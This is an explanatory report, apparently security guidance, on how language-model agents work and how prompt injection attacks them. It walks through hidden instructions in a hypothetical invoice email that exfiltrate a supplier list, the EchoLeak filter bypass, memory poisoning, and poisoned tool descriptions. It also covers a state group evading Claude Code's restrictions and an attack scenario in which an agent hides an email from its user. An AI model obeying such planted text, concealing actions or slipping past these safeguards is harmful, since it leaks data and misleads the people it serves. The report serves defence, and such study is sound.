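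The success rates are for a very strong attacker. The researchers put no tight limit on computing, and against the detectors their software could see the confidence score after each attempt. The sender of the invoice email wouldn't get that feedback from the firm's assistant. The researchers also tested the 12 defences in different ways, so a difference of a few points between two of them doesn't show which is stronger. The experiments date from 2025, so they don't provide a success rate for newer products. They do establish that a low success rate, whoever reports it, is poor evidence of security if it comes from a fixed set of old attacks.

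Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But a detector strict enough to catch subtle injections also flags more legitimate mail, since a successful injection can look like an ordinary note about office policy. David C similarly advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces it.

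### When other software uses the output

An employee who reads a model's summary before acting on it is a safeguard only if no software has already acted on the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues warn about applications that pass this output directly to other software, for instance to fill part of a web page or build a command.

Suppose the firm's assistant runs in a web browser and displays summaries with formatting and pictures. To show a picture, the browser fetches a file from an address given in the page. If the hostile email causes the model to write a picture address on the attacker's server that contains part of the employee's private correspondence, the browser sends that text to the attacker as soon as it displays the summary, without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers have demonstrated leaks through automatically loaded images. The fault lies partly in the display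 software, which could block this route even after a successful injection by showing summaries as plain text or loading pictures only from approved addresses.

The same problem can turn a prompt injection into an attack on a database. In 2022, Willison was experimenting with prompts that turned plain-English questions into SQL queries. Parameterised queries offer little protection there, because the model writes the whole command, not just the values inserted into it. The developer has to limit what any command can do, for example by connecting through an account with read-only access to the sales table.

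Web developers have long treated whatever a visitor types as untrusted. They should treat a model's summary the same way if a stranger's email went into it, even though the summary comes from the firm's own server and looks like the firm's own text. An application becomes an agent once its software runs the model's commands in a loop.

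## What makes a system agentic

The firm's mail agent may use the same model as its email assistant. What makes it an agent is a loop in the surrounding software:

1. Assemble the context from the system prompt, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of everything done so far.
2. Call the model.
3. Look for a tool request in the output. If there is none, give the output to the user and stop.
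4. Check the request against the firm's permission rules, which may require a person's approval.
5. Run the tool.
6. Add the request and its result to the record, and return to step 1.

A programmer can write a basic agent loop in a few dozen lines of code. Most loops stop after a set number of turns because they might otherwise never end. If a request fails the permission check, the software records the refusal in place of a result, and the model may then generate a different request.

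### Three turns of the mail agent

Suppose the hostile invoice email is for £8,200, and the employee has told the agent to deal with the morning's mail. The first context contains the system prompt, the employee's instruction, the tool descriptions and the email. The model outputs a request to open the supplier's order on the shared drive. The software confirms that the agent's account has permission to read the folder, opens the file and adds its text to the record.

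On the second turn, the context also contains the order, which is for £2,800. The model outputs a request to send the accounts department a message about the difference. The software checks that the address is inside the firm, sends the message and records that it was sent.

On the third turn, the output is a short note telling the employee that the amounts disagree and that accounts has the question. It contains no tool request, so the loop stops.

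The request to email accounts depended on a file that the software hadn't opened when the employee gave the instruction, not on a rule someone had written about mismatched invoices. A different file might have led to a different action. The model retains nothing between calls, so all continuity comes from the record. Because that record includes the email, the attacker's words can influence every later request in the session.

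### Memory, plans and additional agents

The record normally disappears when the task ends, and a long record may not fit in the context. Developers therefore add memory, a store outside the model where the software saves notes to retrieve later. The mail agent's software might save "Harlow Ltd invoices go to accounts" on Monday and add the note to the model's context on Friday.

An agent's plan is usually just text. The model writes a list of steps, which stays in the context and makes later outputs more likely to follow those steps. The model can rewrite the list when a step fails. Nothing forces the agent to keep to its plan unless a developer adds a separate check.

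An additional agent can be the same loop, run as a tool. If the mail agent needs every bank account that a supplier has used, the software can start a second loop, which reads a hundred old letters in its own context and returns only the list. This keeps the letters out of the main context, but the main model then has to rely on the list without receiving its sources. Programs made of several agents predate language models. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) describes Sumpy, a file-maintenance program made of four smaller agents that explored the file system, compressed files, backed them up, and put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy.

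### Agents and fixed workflows

Many products that call a language model several times have no such loop. The firm could write software that always fetches a supplier's order, uses the model to check whether the amounts match, and emails the accounts department if they don't. Anthropic called this a workflow in a December 2024 engineering post, because code written in advance determines how the models and tools work together. In an agent, the model directs the process and the use of tools. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, adds that agents adapt to intermediate results and feedback from their environment.

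The invoice workflow has two possible paths, and a tester can try both. An agent with three tools can call them in 59,049 different sequences over ten turns, before counting the files it might open or the messages it might write. No one can test every combination. A workflow is therefore often the better choice when the developer already knows the steps.

Some designs fall in between. For instance, a workflow may let the model choose one of five branches, or contain a small agent at one step. For any particular action, it is useful to ask whether a programmer or the model's output determined that it would come next.

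### What the definitions require

AI researchers used the word "agent" long before language models, and in a much broader sense. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. This covers people and robots, and could even include a pocket calculator, whose action is to display a result. The chapter calls it unhelpful to view a calculator this way, and presents the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

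*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) sets out a "weak" notion of agency with four properties. An agent operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Under the paper's stronger notion, developers also describe or build the system in terms of beliefs and intentions. The paper cites Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one could consistently describe as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to, but this description adds nothing because people already understand how a switch works.

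Security agencies need a narrower meaning. In April 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) released joint guidance in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The table compares the guidance's wording with the older definitions and NIST's two.

| Definition | What counts | Goal | Human involvement | AI model |
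|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Anything that senses and acts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | A hardware or software system | Pursued on its own initiative | No direct intervention | Not required |
| Glossary by Vassilev and colleagues | "Software programs" | "Externally-specified" | Actions are "self-directed" | Not required |
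| Use cases from NIST | "AI agent systems" | "Complex goals" | "Limited human supervision" | Implied |
| Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre | "One or more agents" | Identified from user directions | Not continuous | Required |

"Externally-specified" is a useful qualification because software can act by itself without having a purpose of its own. The mail agent's goal, for example, comes from the employee. Franklin and Graesser wrote that an agent pursues "its own agenda", but they accepted that a designer may have supplied it.

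Whether a system has "limited human supervision" depends on how a firm runs it as well as what it contains. If the employee watched the mail agent all morning, the software would be the same but would fit NIST's description less well.

The wording of the Five Eyes guidance also differs between editions. The Australian edition says that agents rely on "an AI model, such as an LLM", whereas the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) says "an LLM". Read literally, only the Australian wording could cover a self-driving car with no language model. Both editions focus mainly on systems built on language models, so the difference probably reflects editing more than disagreement.

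### "AI agent" and "agentic AI"

Writers also disagree about whether "AI agent" and "agentic AI" mean different things. In the Five Eyes guidance, an agentic AI system contains one or more agents. Anthropic's "agentic systems" include fixed workflows as well as agents, which makes "agentic" the wider term. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Ranjan Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reserves "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents cooperate, and uses "AI agent" for a single agent with a narrower task.

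None of these conventions has become standard. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest, in which "agency" is the property, "agent" the role and "agentic" the adjective. On that usage, a firm should ask a supplier what a product can do without approval, because it gains nothing by asking whether the product is an agent or agentic AI.

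Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Nearly thirty years later, Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the word seem to assume everyone else shares their definition.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and colleagues decline to draw a line between agents and other systems. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

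- Underspecification: people give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its developers had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another or look far ahead.

To write a literature review with a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would decide which papers were relevant, and the user might no longer be able to make that choice.

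The Five Eyes guidance lists almost the same four features, but has "acting autonomously" where Chan and colleagues have directness of impact. They deliberately kept autonomy separate from agency. They consider a factory robot that runs for months without an operator autonomous but not an agent, because it works within strict confines and affects only the product it is making.

Chan and colleagues argue that calling software an agent is useful because it corrects the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. One objection is that the word distracts from the responsibility of the people who built the software. Chan and colleagues agree that these people remain responsible, and compare them to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

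*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and scores systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Its autonomy scale adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation. At level 2, a system carries out a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over. At level 3, it handles most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at level 4, it needs no help in certain circumstances. A mail agent that must ask before making any payment would be at about level 3.

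A system's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades has lower efficacy than one that can execute them. Goal complexity is how intricate a system's goals can be, and generality is how many kinds of task it can perform.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
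| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A single ranking would be misleading. AlphaGo and Claude with tools have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that one model's profile can change greatly with its tools and environment.

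However, the efficacy scale fits office software poorly. It divides environments into simulated, "mediated" (where a system affects the outside world only through people) and physical. A mail agent can send a message or pay an invoice without a human intermediary and without moving a physical object, so it fits none of the three. Claude with tools scores 3 as a mostly mediated system, which may understate what it could do with access to a bank account.

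*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its levels on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. This scale is easier for a firm to apply because it can decide what its employees must approve.

### Six hard cases

In this report, an agent is a system that uses a language model and has three properties. It chooses its actions, it has the authority to execute them, and it is persistent, meaning that the results of one action affect its choice of the next.

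| System | Does a model choose the next action? | Does it act without approval? | Do results affect later choices? | Agent here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule-based trading algorithm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes, within the game | Yes | No, it has no language model |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not, for the same reason |
| Chatbot that decides when to search the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with limited tools |
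| Coding assistant with approval for every command | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with a person at step 4 |

A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, as they admit, because it senses the temperature and acts on it, which changes what it senses next. The definition excludes a payroll program, which runs once and whose output doesn't normally affect its later input. But the thermostat's designer fixed its response to every temperature, so it doesn't choose its actions in the sense that matters here.

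Much automated trading software isn't agentic either. A predictive model may estimate the chance that a share will rise, and the software may then buy the share if the estimate exceeds a threshold, just as the mail server junks a message above a certain spam score. Such software can lose large sums in seconds, so a system that isn't an agent can still be dangerous. If a language model read the news and chose which orders to place, the system would be an agent.

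AlphaGo and self-driving cars are agents in the textbook sense, and Russell and Norvig's main worked example is an automated taxi. This report excludes them by convention, for the practical reason that attacks on them work differently. Misleading a car's vision model requires changing what its cameras see, as with the stickers on the stop sign, whereas anyone who can get a sentence into a language model's context can try to give it an instruction. A car that used a language model to plan its route would be exposed to both kinds of attack.

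A chatbot with web search could be either a workflow or an agent. If the software runs one search for every question and adds the results to the context, the chatbot is a workflow with retrieval. If the model decides whether to search, reads the results and then requests another search, the chatbot is an agent, even though it can only look things up.

The coding assistant has choice and persistence, but the user keeps the authority to execute. If it only displayed commands for the user to copy into a terminal, the user would do step 5 by hand, and the product would be an ordinary generative assistant. An approval button replaces the copying with one click. A user who has approved fifty harmless commands may click without reading the next one, and many products let users turn approval off. The assistant should therefore be classified by what it can execute, with approval counted as a safeguard.

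Choice of action is the most useful criterion for identifying agents, because it separates them from thermostats, trading rules and workflows. Authority to execute mainly determines how much harm a bad choice can do. Persistence rules out systems that act only once, such as a program that runs a single database query written by a model, but every system in the table, including the thermostat, is persistent.

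### From softbots to coding agents

The mail agent is an old idea. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their 1995 survey with imagined assistants that sorted a user's email by importance and, when a conference accepted the user's paper, looked into travel without being asked. One consultancy had forecast an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Researchers at the time built "softbots", programs that ran ordinary operating-system commands, such as those for listing and moving files, much as coding agents do today. But programmers had to describe in a formal language what each command did, so softbots could do only tasks that someone had carefully modelled.

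Reinforcement learning let software learn which actions to choose. In the standard account by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which Chan and colleagues quote, an agent selects actions, and the environment responds with new situations and numerical rewards that the agent tries to maximise over time. In 2013 DeepMind researchers used this method to train a network to play Atari games from the screen's pixels, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. These systems played very well, but they could choose only among the moves of the game they had trained on.

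A language model can choose among tools it never used in training if it is given a written description of each. OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early step toward this. It was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to answer questions with a text-only browser, using commands to search, follow links and quote passages. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task.

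In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method of prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions. After each action, the software added the result to the context, as in the loop above. With one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct completed 71% of tasks in a text game about household chores, compared with 37% for an earlier system trained on many demonstrations.

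AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made the loop widely known. Users gave it a goal, and it repeatedly called GPT-4 to generate subtasks and carry them out. It often repeated steps without making progress. Part of the difficulty is that the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%.

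Anthropic released "computer use" in October 2024. The model receives a screenshot and requests a mouse movement, a click or some typing, so it can operate programs that nobody has adapted for it. Given only screenshots, the first version completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work.

A month later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools. Previously, developers often wrote a separate connector for each combination of application and service, so ten applications and twenty services could need 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 30. A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server. The agent's software requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted inputs. The software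 puts these descriptions in the context, sends the model's tool requests to the server and adds the results to the record. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025.

MCP standardises these messages, but the developer and the firm still decide which requests to allow. MCP also brings text written by the server's author, including the tool descriptions, into the model's context.

Coding became the first large use of such agents. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agent in May. These products read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and use the error messages to try again. Programming suits this loop because tests give quick feedback and developers can usually reverse a bad edit. Later versions added sub-agents, each working in its own context.

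Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring the complexity of an agent's goals partly by how long the same tasks take people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, does this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These hours are the person's working time, and an agent may take much more or less. Most of the tasks are software problems that a computer can score, so the result is weak evidence of how long a mail agent could handle a firm's correspondence without a serious mistake.

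## How agents are attacked and misused through their tools

Suppose the hostile invoice email also contains a line of white text on a white background, with an instruction to attach the firm's supplier list to the reply as proof that the invoice has reached the right company. The employee has again asked the mail agent to handle the morning's email.

On the first turn of the loop, the model outputs a request to open the supplier list on the shared drive. The agent's account can read that folder because the employee can, so the software opens the file. On the second turn, the model outputs a request to reply to the sender with the list attached. In the earlier example, the software checked that the address was inside the firm, but an agent that answers suppliers can't have that rule, so the message goes out. On the third turn, the model writes a note telling the employee that it has acknowledged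 the invoice. The attacker now has the names, contacts and bank details of the firm's suppliers.

The same injected text could only have caused the summarising assistant to mislead the employee. The agent acted on the text directly, so nobody had to believe it for the attack to work. The logs record an authorised account opening a file and sending an email, which are routine actions for that account.

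### A deputy working for someone else

This is the confused deputy problem, which David C sees in language models. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in 1988, after a user told a compiler (a program that translates source code) to save some output to a shared computer's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry the permission of the person behind it. The mail agent's software would then run each tool request with the permissions of whoever's words caused it. The sender of the email can't open the shared drive, so a request caused by that email couldn't retrieve the supplier list. But the software can't determine whose words caused a request, because every token the model generates depends on the whole context. It therefore gives every request the employee's authority.

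In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated a similar attack on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack, which they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), could leak data without the user doing anything in response to it (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model then leaked confidential text by putting it into the address of an automatically loaded picture, as in the earlier example of the summarising assistant. Microsoft normally blocked pictures from unknown sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft service that the block allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaw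 and said it had affected no customers.

In this attack Copilot was answering a question, so it was closer to the summarising assistant than to the mail agent. It needed no tool for sending mail. Anyone listing an agent's tools should therefore also list what the surrounding software does automatically with the model's output.

### Memory, connectors and other agents

Outside data, third-party tools and memory each widen an agent's attack surface, according to the Five Eyes guidance summarised in Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

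If an agent has memory, an attack can outlast the session in which it began. Suppose the email leads the model to save the note "Harlow Ltd has a new bank account, already verified". On Friday, the software adds that note to the context while the agent handles a genuine Harlow invoice. The hostile email is no longer in the context, and the note looks like any other that the agent saved. Deleting the email doesn't delete the note. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed a version of this attack in 2024, when he used untrusted content to plant instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac application. In later conversations, the application sent whatever the user typed to his server.

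Connectors carry a similar risk because the software puts tool descriptions in the model's context. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs built an MCP server whose one tool added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's private keys and pass them along in an extra field. Many applications showed users only a short name for the tool, so users didn't see the instructions the model received. A server's author can also change the description after the user has approved the tool.

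A malicious connector can steal data without manipulating the model. In September 2025, Koi Security found that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, was leaking their messages. Fifteen versions had worked properly, but the next added a line that sent the package's author a blind copy of every email. This was ordinary malicious code that a reviewer could have found. It exposed so much because users had given a stranger's software access to all their agents' outgoing mail.

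An injection can also spread from one agent to another. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a worm that targeted email assistants in a laboratory. It used text that led an assistant to leak data and copy the same text into its replies. Such a worm keeps spreading if each infection causes more than one new infection on average. If each hijacked agent writes to 20 others and 10% of those follow the text, each infection causes two more, and the number of new infections doubles with every round. If only 4% follow it, each infection causes 0.8 more on average and the outbreak dies out. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore stop a worm, even if it would do little to protect a single firm from a determined attacker.

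In a system with several agents, one agent may read the hostile text and another may act on it. Wang and Zhang, of MIT and the University of Chicago, followed a unique marker through such systems in 950 runs with five models. They recorded whether the marker reached an agent, stayed in the system, passed to another agent, and led to an action. The marker reached every model, but results at the later stages varied, so they treat injection as a problem of how developers connect the agents. Recording only whether an attack succeeded would not show where a developer could have stopped it.

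### Whether the AI mattered in the Salesloft Drift theft

An attacker can also steal an agent's credentials and use them directly. Agents usually connect to other services with access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program uses instead of a password. (These are unrelated to the tokens a language model reads.) The user logs in once, perhaps with a code from a phone, and the service issues a token that stays valid afterwards. Anyone who copies the token gets the same access without logging in.

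In August 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent owned by Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. According to Larry Kovalsky of Netskope, a security vendor, the attackers took data from more than 700 organisations and then searched it for more credentials.

This was a conventional theft from a supplier, and it didn't require deceiving a language model. The attackers could have done the same with tokens from a calendar program or a contact form. According to Salesloft's account of the investigation, an intruder had entered its code repository months earlier and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. That doesn't fit Kovalsky's claim that nobody had to breach Drift itself.

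The AI may still have contributed indirectly. Kovalsky argues that agents tend to accumulate access because each new connection solves an immediate problem and no one reviews the total. A chat agent that answers open-ended questions gives its owner a reason to grant broad access, whereas a contact form only needs permission to add a record. But this argument is about how firms set permissions, and Netskope sells products that monitor them. The theft is good evidence for using narrow, short-lived tokens, but it isn't evidence of how well models resist injection. Statistics on "AI agent attacks" that include it combine two problems that need different solutions.

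### How often hijacking succeeds

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested "agent hijacking", its name for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The tests, described in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with tools for email, travel, chat and banking. In each trial, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a legitimate task, and the data it read contained a hostile instruction.

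The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model hadn't changed, so testing only the existing attacks would have made the agent seem safer than it was.

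Averages can also hide which attacks succeed. Across five hostile tasks, the mean success rate was 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which succeeded often, was to download and run a malicious program that could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The longest task was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. It succeeded less often but would be much more serious for a firm.

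*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, a single query produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

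A later competition required attackers to hide what they had done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the final answer concealed it. The action would usually appear in the agent's full log, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long for most users to inspect.

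The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi succeeded about half as often.

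These rates apply to attackers who could see the conversation, knew which tool call to aim for, and got immediate feedback. The sender of the invoice email would lack most of these advantages. But each attacker controlled only one piece of text and had one turn, so the competition didn't measure attacks that build up over several messages.

Newer figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where the agent encountered the hostile text. For a browser agent on the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives 31% before safeguards took effect. Cross reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones.

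Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition with hidden attacks, launched a public tracker late in 2026 that counts a model as compromised if any of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a compromise rate of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose parameters anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the 15 attacks were independent, each would succeed about 0.16% of the time against Argon and about 17% of the time against Nemotron. The best models have probably improved a good deal since the 2025 tests, but a firm's risk now depends heavily on which model it chooses, and none of these models eliminates that risk.

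### How exposure accumulates

A low rate per item can still become a high rate per month, because an agent reads so much. Assume a 1% chance that any given item, such as an email or a web page, hijacks the agent. That could mean that one item in twenty is hostile and one hostile item in five works. If the items are independent, the chance of at least one hijack in 100 items is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

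If each item has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, an agent that reads 50 items a day has a 63% chance of being hijacked at least once in two days. A 1% rate is high for most mailboxes, but a much lower rate only delays the problem. At one hijack per 100,000 items, an agent that reads 100 items on each of 250 working days has a 22% chance of at least one hijack in a year.

The calculation assumes that hijacks are independent, and if they aren't, it can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk if hijacks cluster. Suppose one firm in a hundred runs an agent that follows any injected text, and the other firms run agents that never do. The average is still 1%, but a firm picked at random has a 1% chance of a hijack however many items its agent reads. CAISI's tests show a milder form of clustering. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across the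 five tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost 100%, so some attacks evidently failed for reasons that repetition didn't change.

Treating attempts as independent understates the risk if one attempt makes the next more likely to work. An attacker may learn from failures, or a hijack may leave a false note in the agent's memory that supports a later malicious email. If each item has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent and that chance doubles after the first 50 items, the chance of at least one hijack in 100 items is 78%, compared with 63% if it stays at 1%.

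Shared models also make the risks of different firms depend on one another. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A thousand firms with similar agents might therefore go a long time without trouble and then all become vulnerable to the same wording in the same week. For an insurer, this would be much worse than a thousand unrelated risks with the same average loss.

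In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. The number of attacks a model has learned to resist is therefore a poor measure of its security and can mislead developers.

### Designs that limit a successful injection

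If some injections will always succeed, developers can still try to limit the harm a hijacked agent can do. NIST's January 2026 request for information (Federal Register, 2026) mentions long-established measures, such as least privilege (giving each program only the access its task requires), and newer design patterns for agents.

In June 2025 Simon Willison described the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak private data to anyone whose text it reads, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak. The mail agent in the supplier-list attack had all three, and so did Copilot in EchoLeak, where it could send data out by loading an image.

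The trifecta covers only data theft. An injection that makes the agent delete files or pay a false invoice need not send anything private to the attacker. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, widens the third property from communicating externally to include changing anything. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place. Removing any one of the properties from the mail agent would mean losing something the firm wants.

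| Property removed | What the firm loses | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: the agent reads only internal mail | Help with suppliers and customers, probably most of the work | Sending text from a colleague's stolen account |
| Private data: no shared drive or old mail | Any check of an invoice against the order | Getting a false or damaging reply sent in the firm's name |
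| Outside effects: the agent only writes drafts | Time, since the employee has to check and send every message | Putting a false statement in a draft |

Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things could do harm even without private data, as the second row of the table shows. The rule is best read as a limit on the worst outcomes. It is easy to apply, though, and a firm can check compliance from a list of the agent's tools without estimating how often the model resists an injection.

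A system called CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps all three properties but separates the choice of actions from the untrusted data. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send accounts the total of Harlow's latest invoice. One model receives only that request and writes a short program:

1. Find the newest email from Harlow Ltd.
2. Extract the invoice total from it.
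3. Send the total to accounts.

A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the total. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before any tool runs, the software checks these labels against written rules, such as a rule that an address taken from an email can't receive a file from the shared drive. The hidden line about the supplier list has no effect, because the model that chooses the actions never reads it. The labels also record whose words a value came from, which is much of what Hardy's remedy requires.

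CaMeL doesn't check whether the data is true, so an attacker can still write a false total in the email, and the program will send it to accounts. The developer also has to write the rules, and a careless rule can let an attack through. In the AgentDojo tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the legitimate tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

The loss may be greater than seven percentage points for a mail agent, because the program has to be written before the system reads the email, and "deal with the morning's correspondence" means doing whatever the emails turn out to require. The developer could let the second model choose among a few approved programs, but the sender would then have some influence over the choice, and the agent would be close to a fixed workflow with branches. Much of the protection comes from removing the freedom that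 made the system an agent. That is worthwhile for routine payments, but not for an assistant that is valuable because it can handle surprises.

### When a person has to approve

The Rule of Two lets an agent keep all three properties if a person supervises it, and many products do this with an approval button. But an agent can make too many requests for a person to check carefully. If the mail agent makes 80 tool requests in a morning and the employee spends a minute on each, checking them takes 80 minutes, perhaps as long as answering the mail would. At five seconds each, checking takes under seven minutes, but the employee won't have time to open attachments.

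An attacker can take advantage of an approval prompt that leaves out details. A button that reads "Send acknowledgement to supplier?" sounds harmless, even when the supplier list is in the attachment. If the model writes the description, the injected text may influence that too. Ordinary code should therefore build the approval screen from the agent's tool request, showing the actual address, the attached files, and any bank account that differs from the one used for the last payment.

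Asking for approval less often also helps. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running its coding agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with restricted access to files and the network, cut approval requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that couldn't reach anything important. The remaining requests concerned actions with real consequences, and an employee is more likely to read five of these a day than eighty requests of every kind. Approval is still weakest when an attack looks like normal work, since an employee who expects to pay Harlow may well approve a payment to the wrong account.

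### Agents in the attacker's hands

An attacker can also run their own agent instead of hijacking someone else's. The agent works in the same loop, but the attacker sets the goal, and the tools scan networks and test passwords.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The group told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless in isolation. This was misuse enablement by NIST's definition, because the group got around Anthropic's restrictions.

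Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at fewer than seven critical points. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* repeats this estimate and also says the agents made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic had already corrected that figure, soon after publishing it, to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

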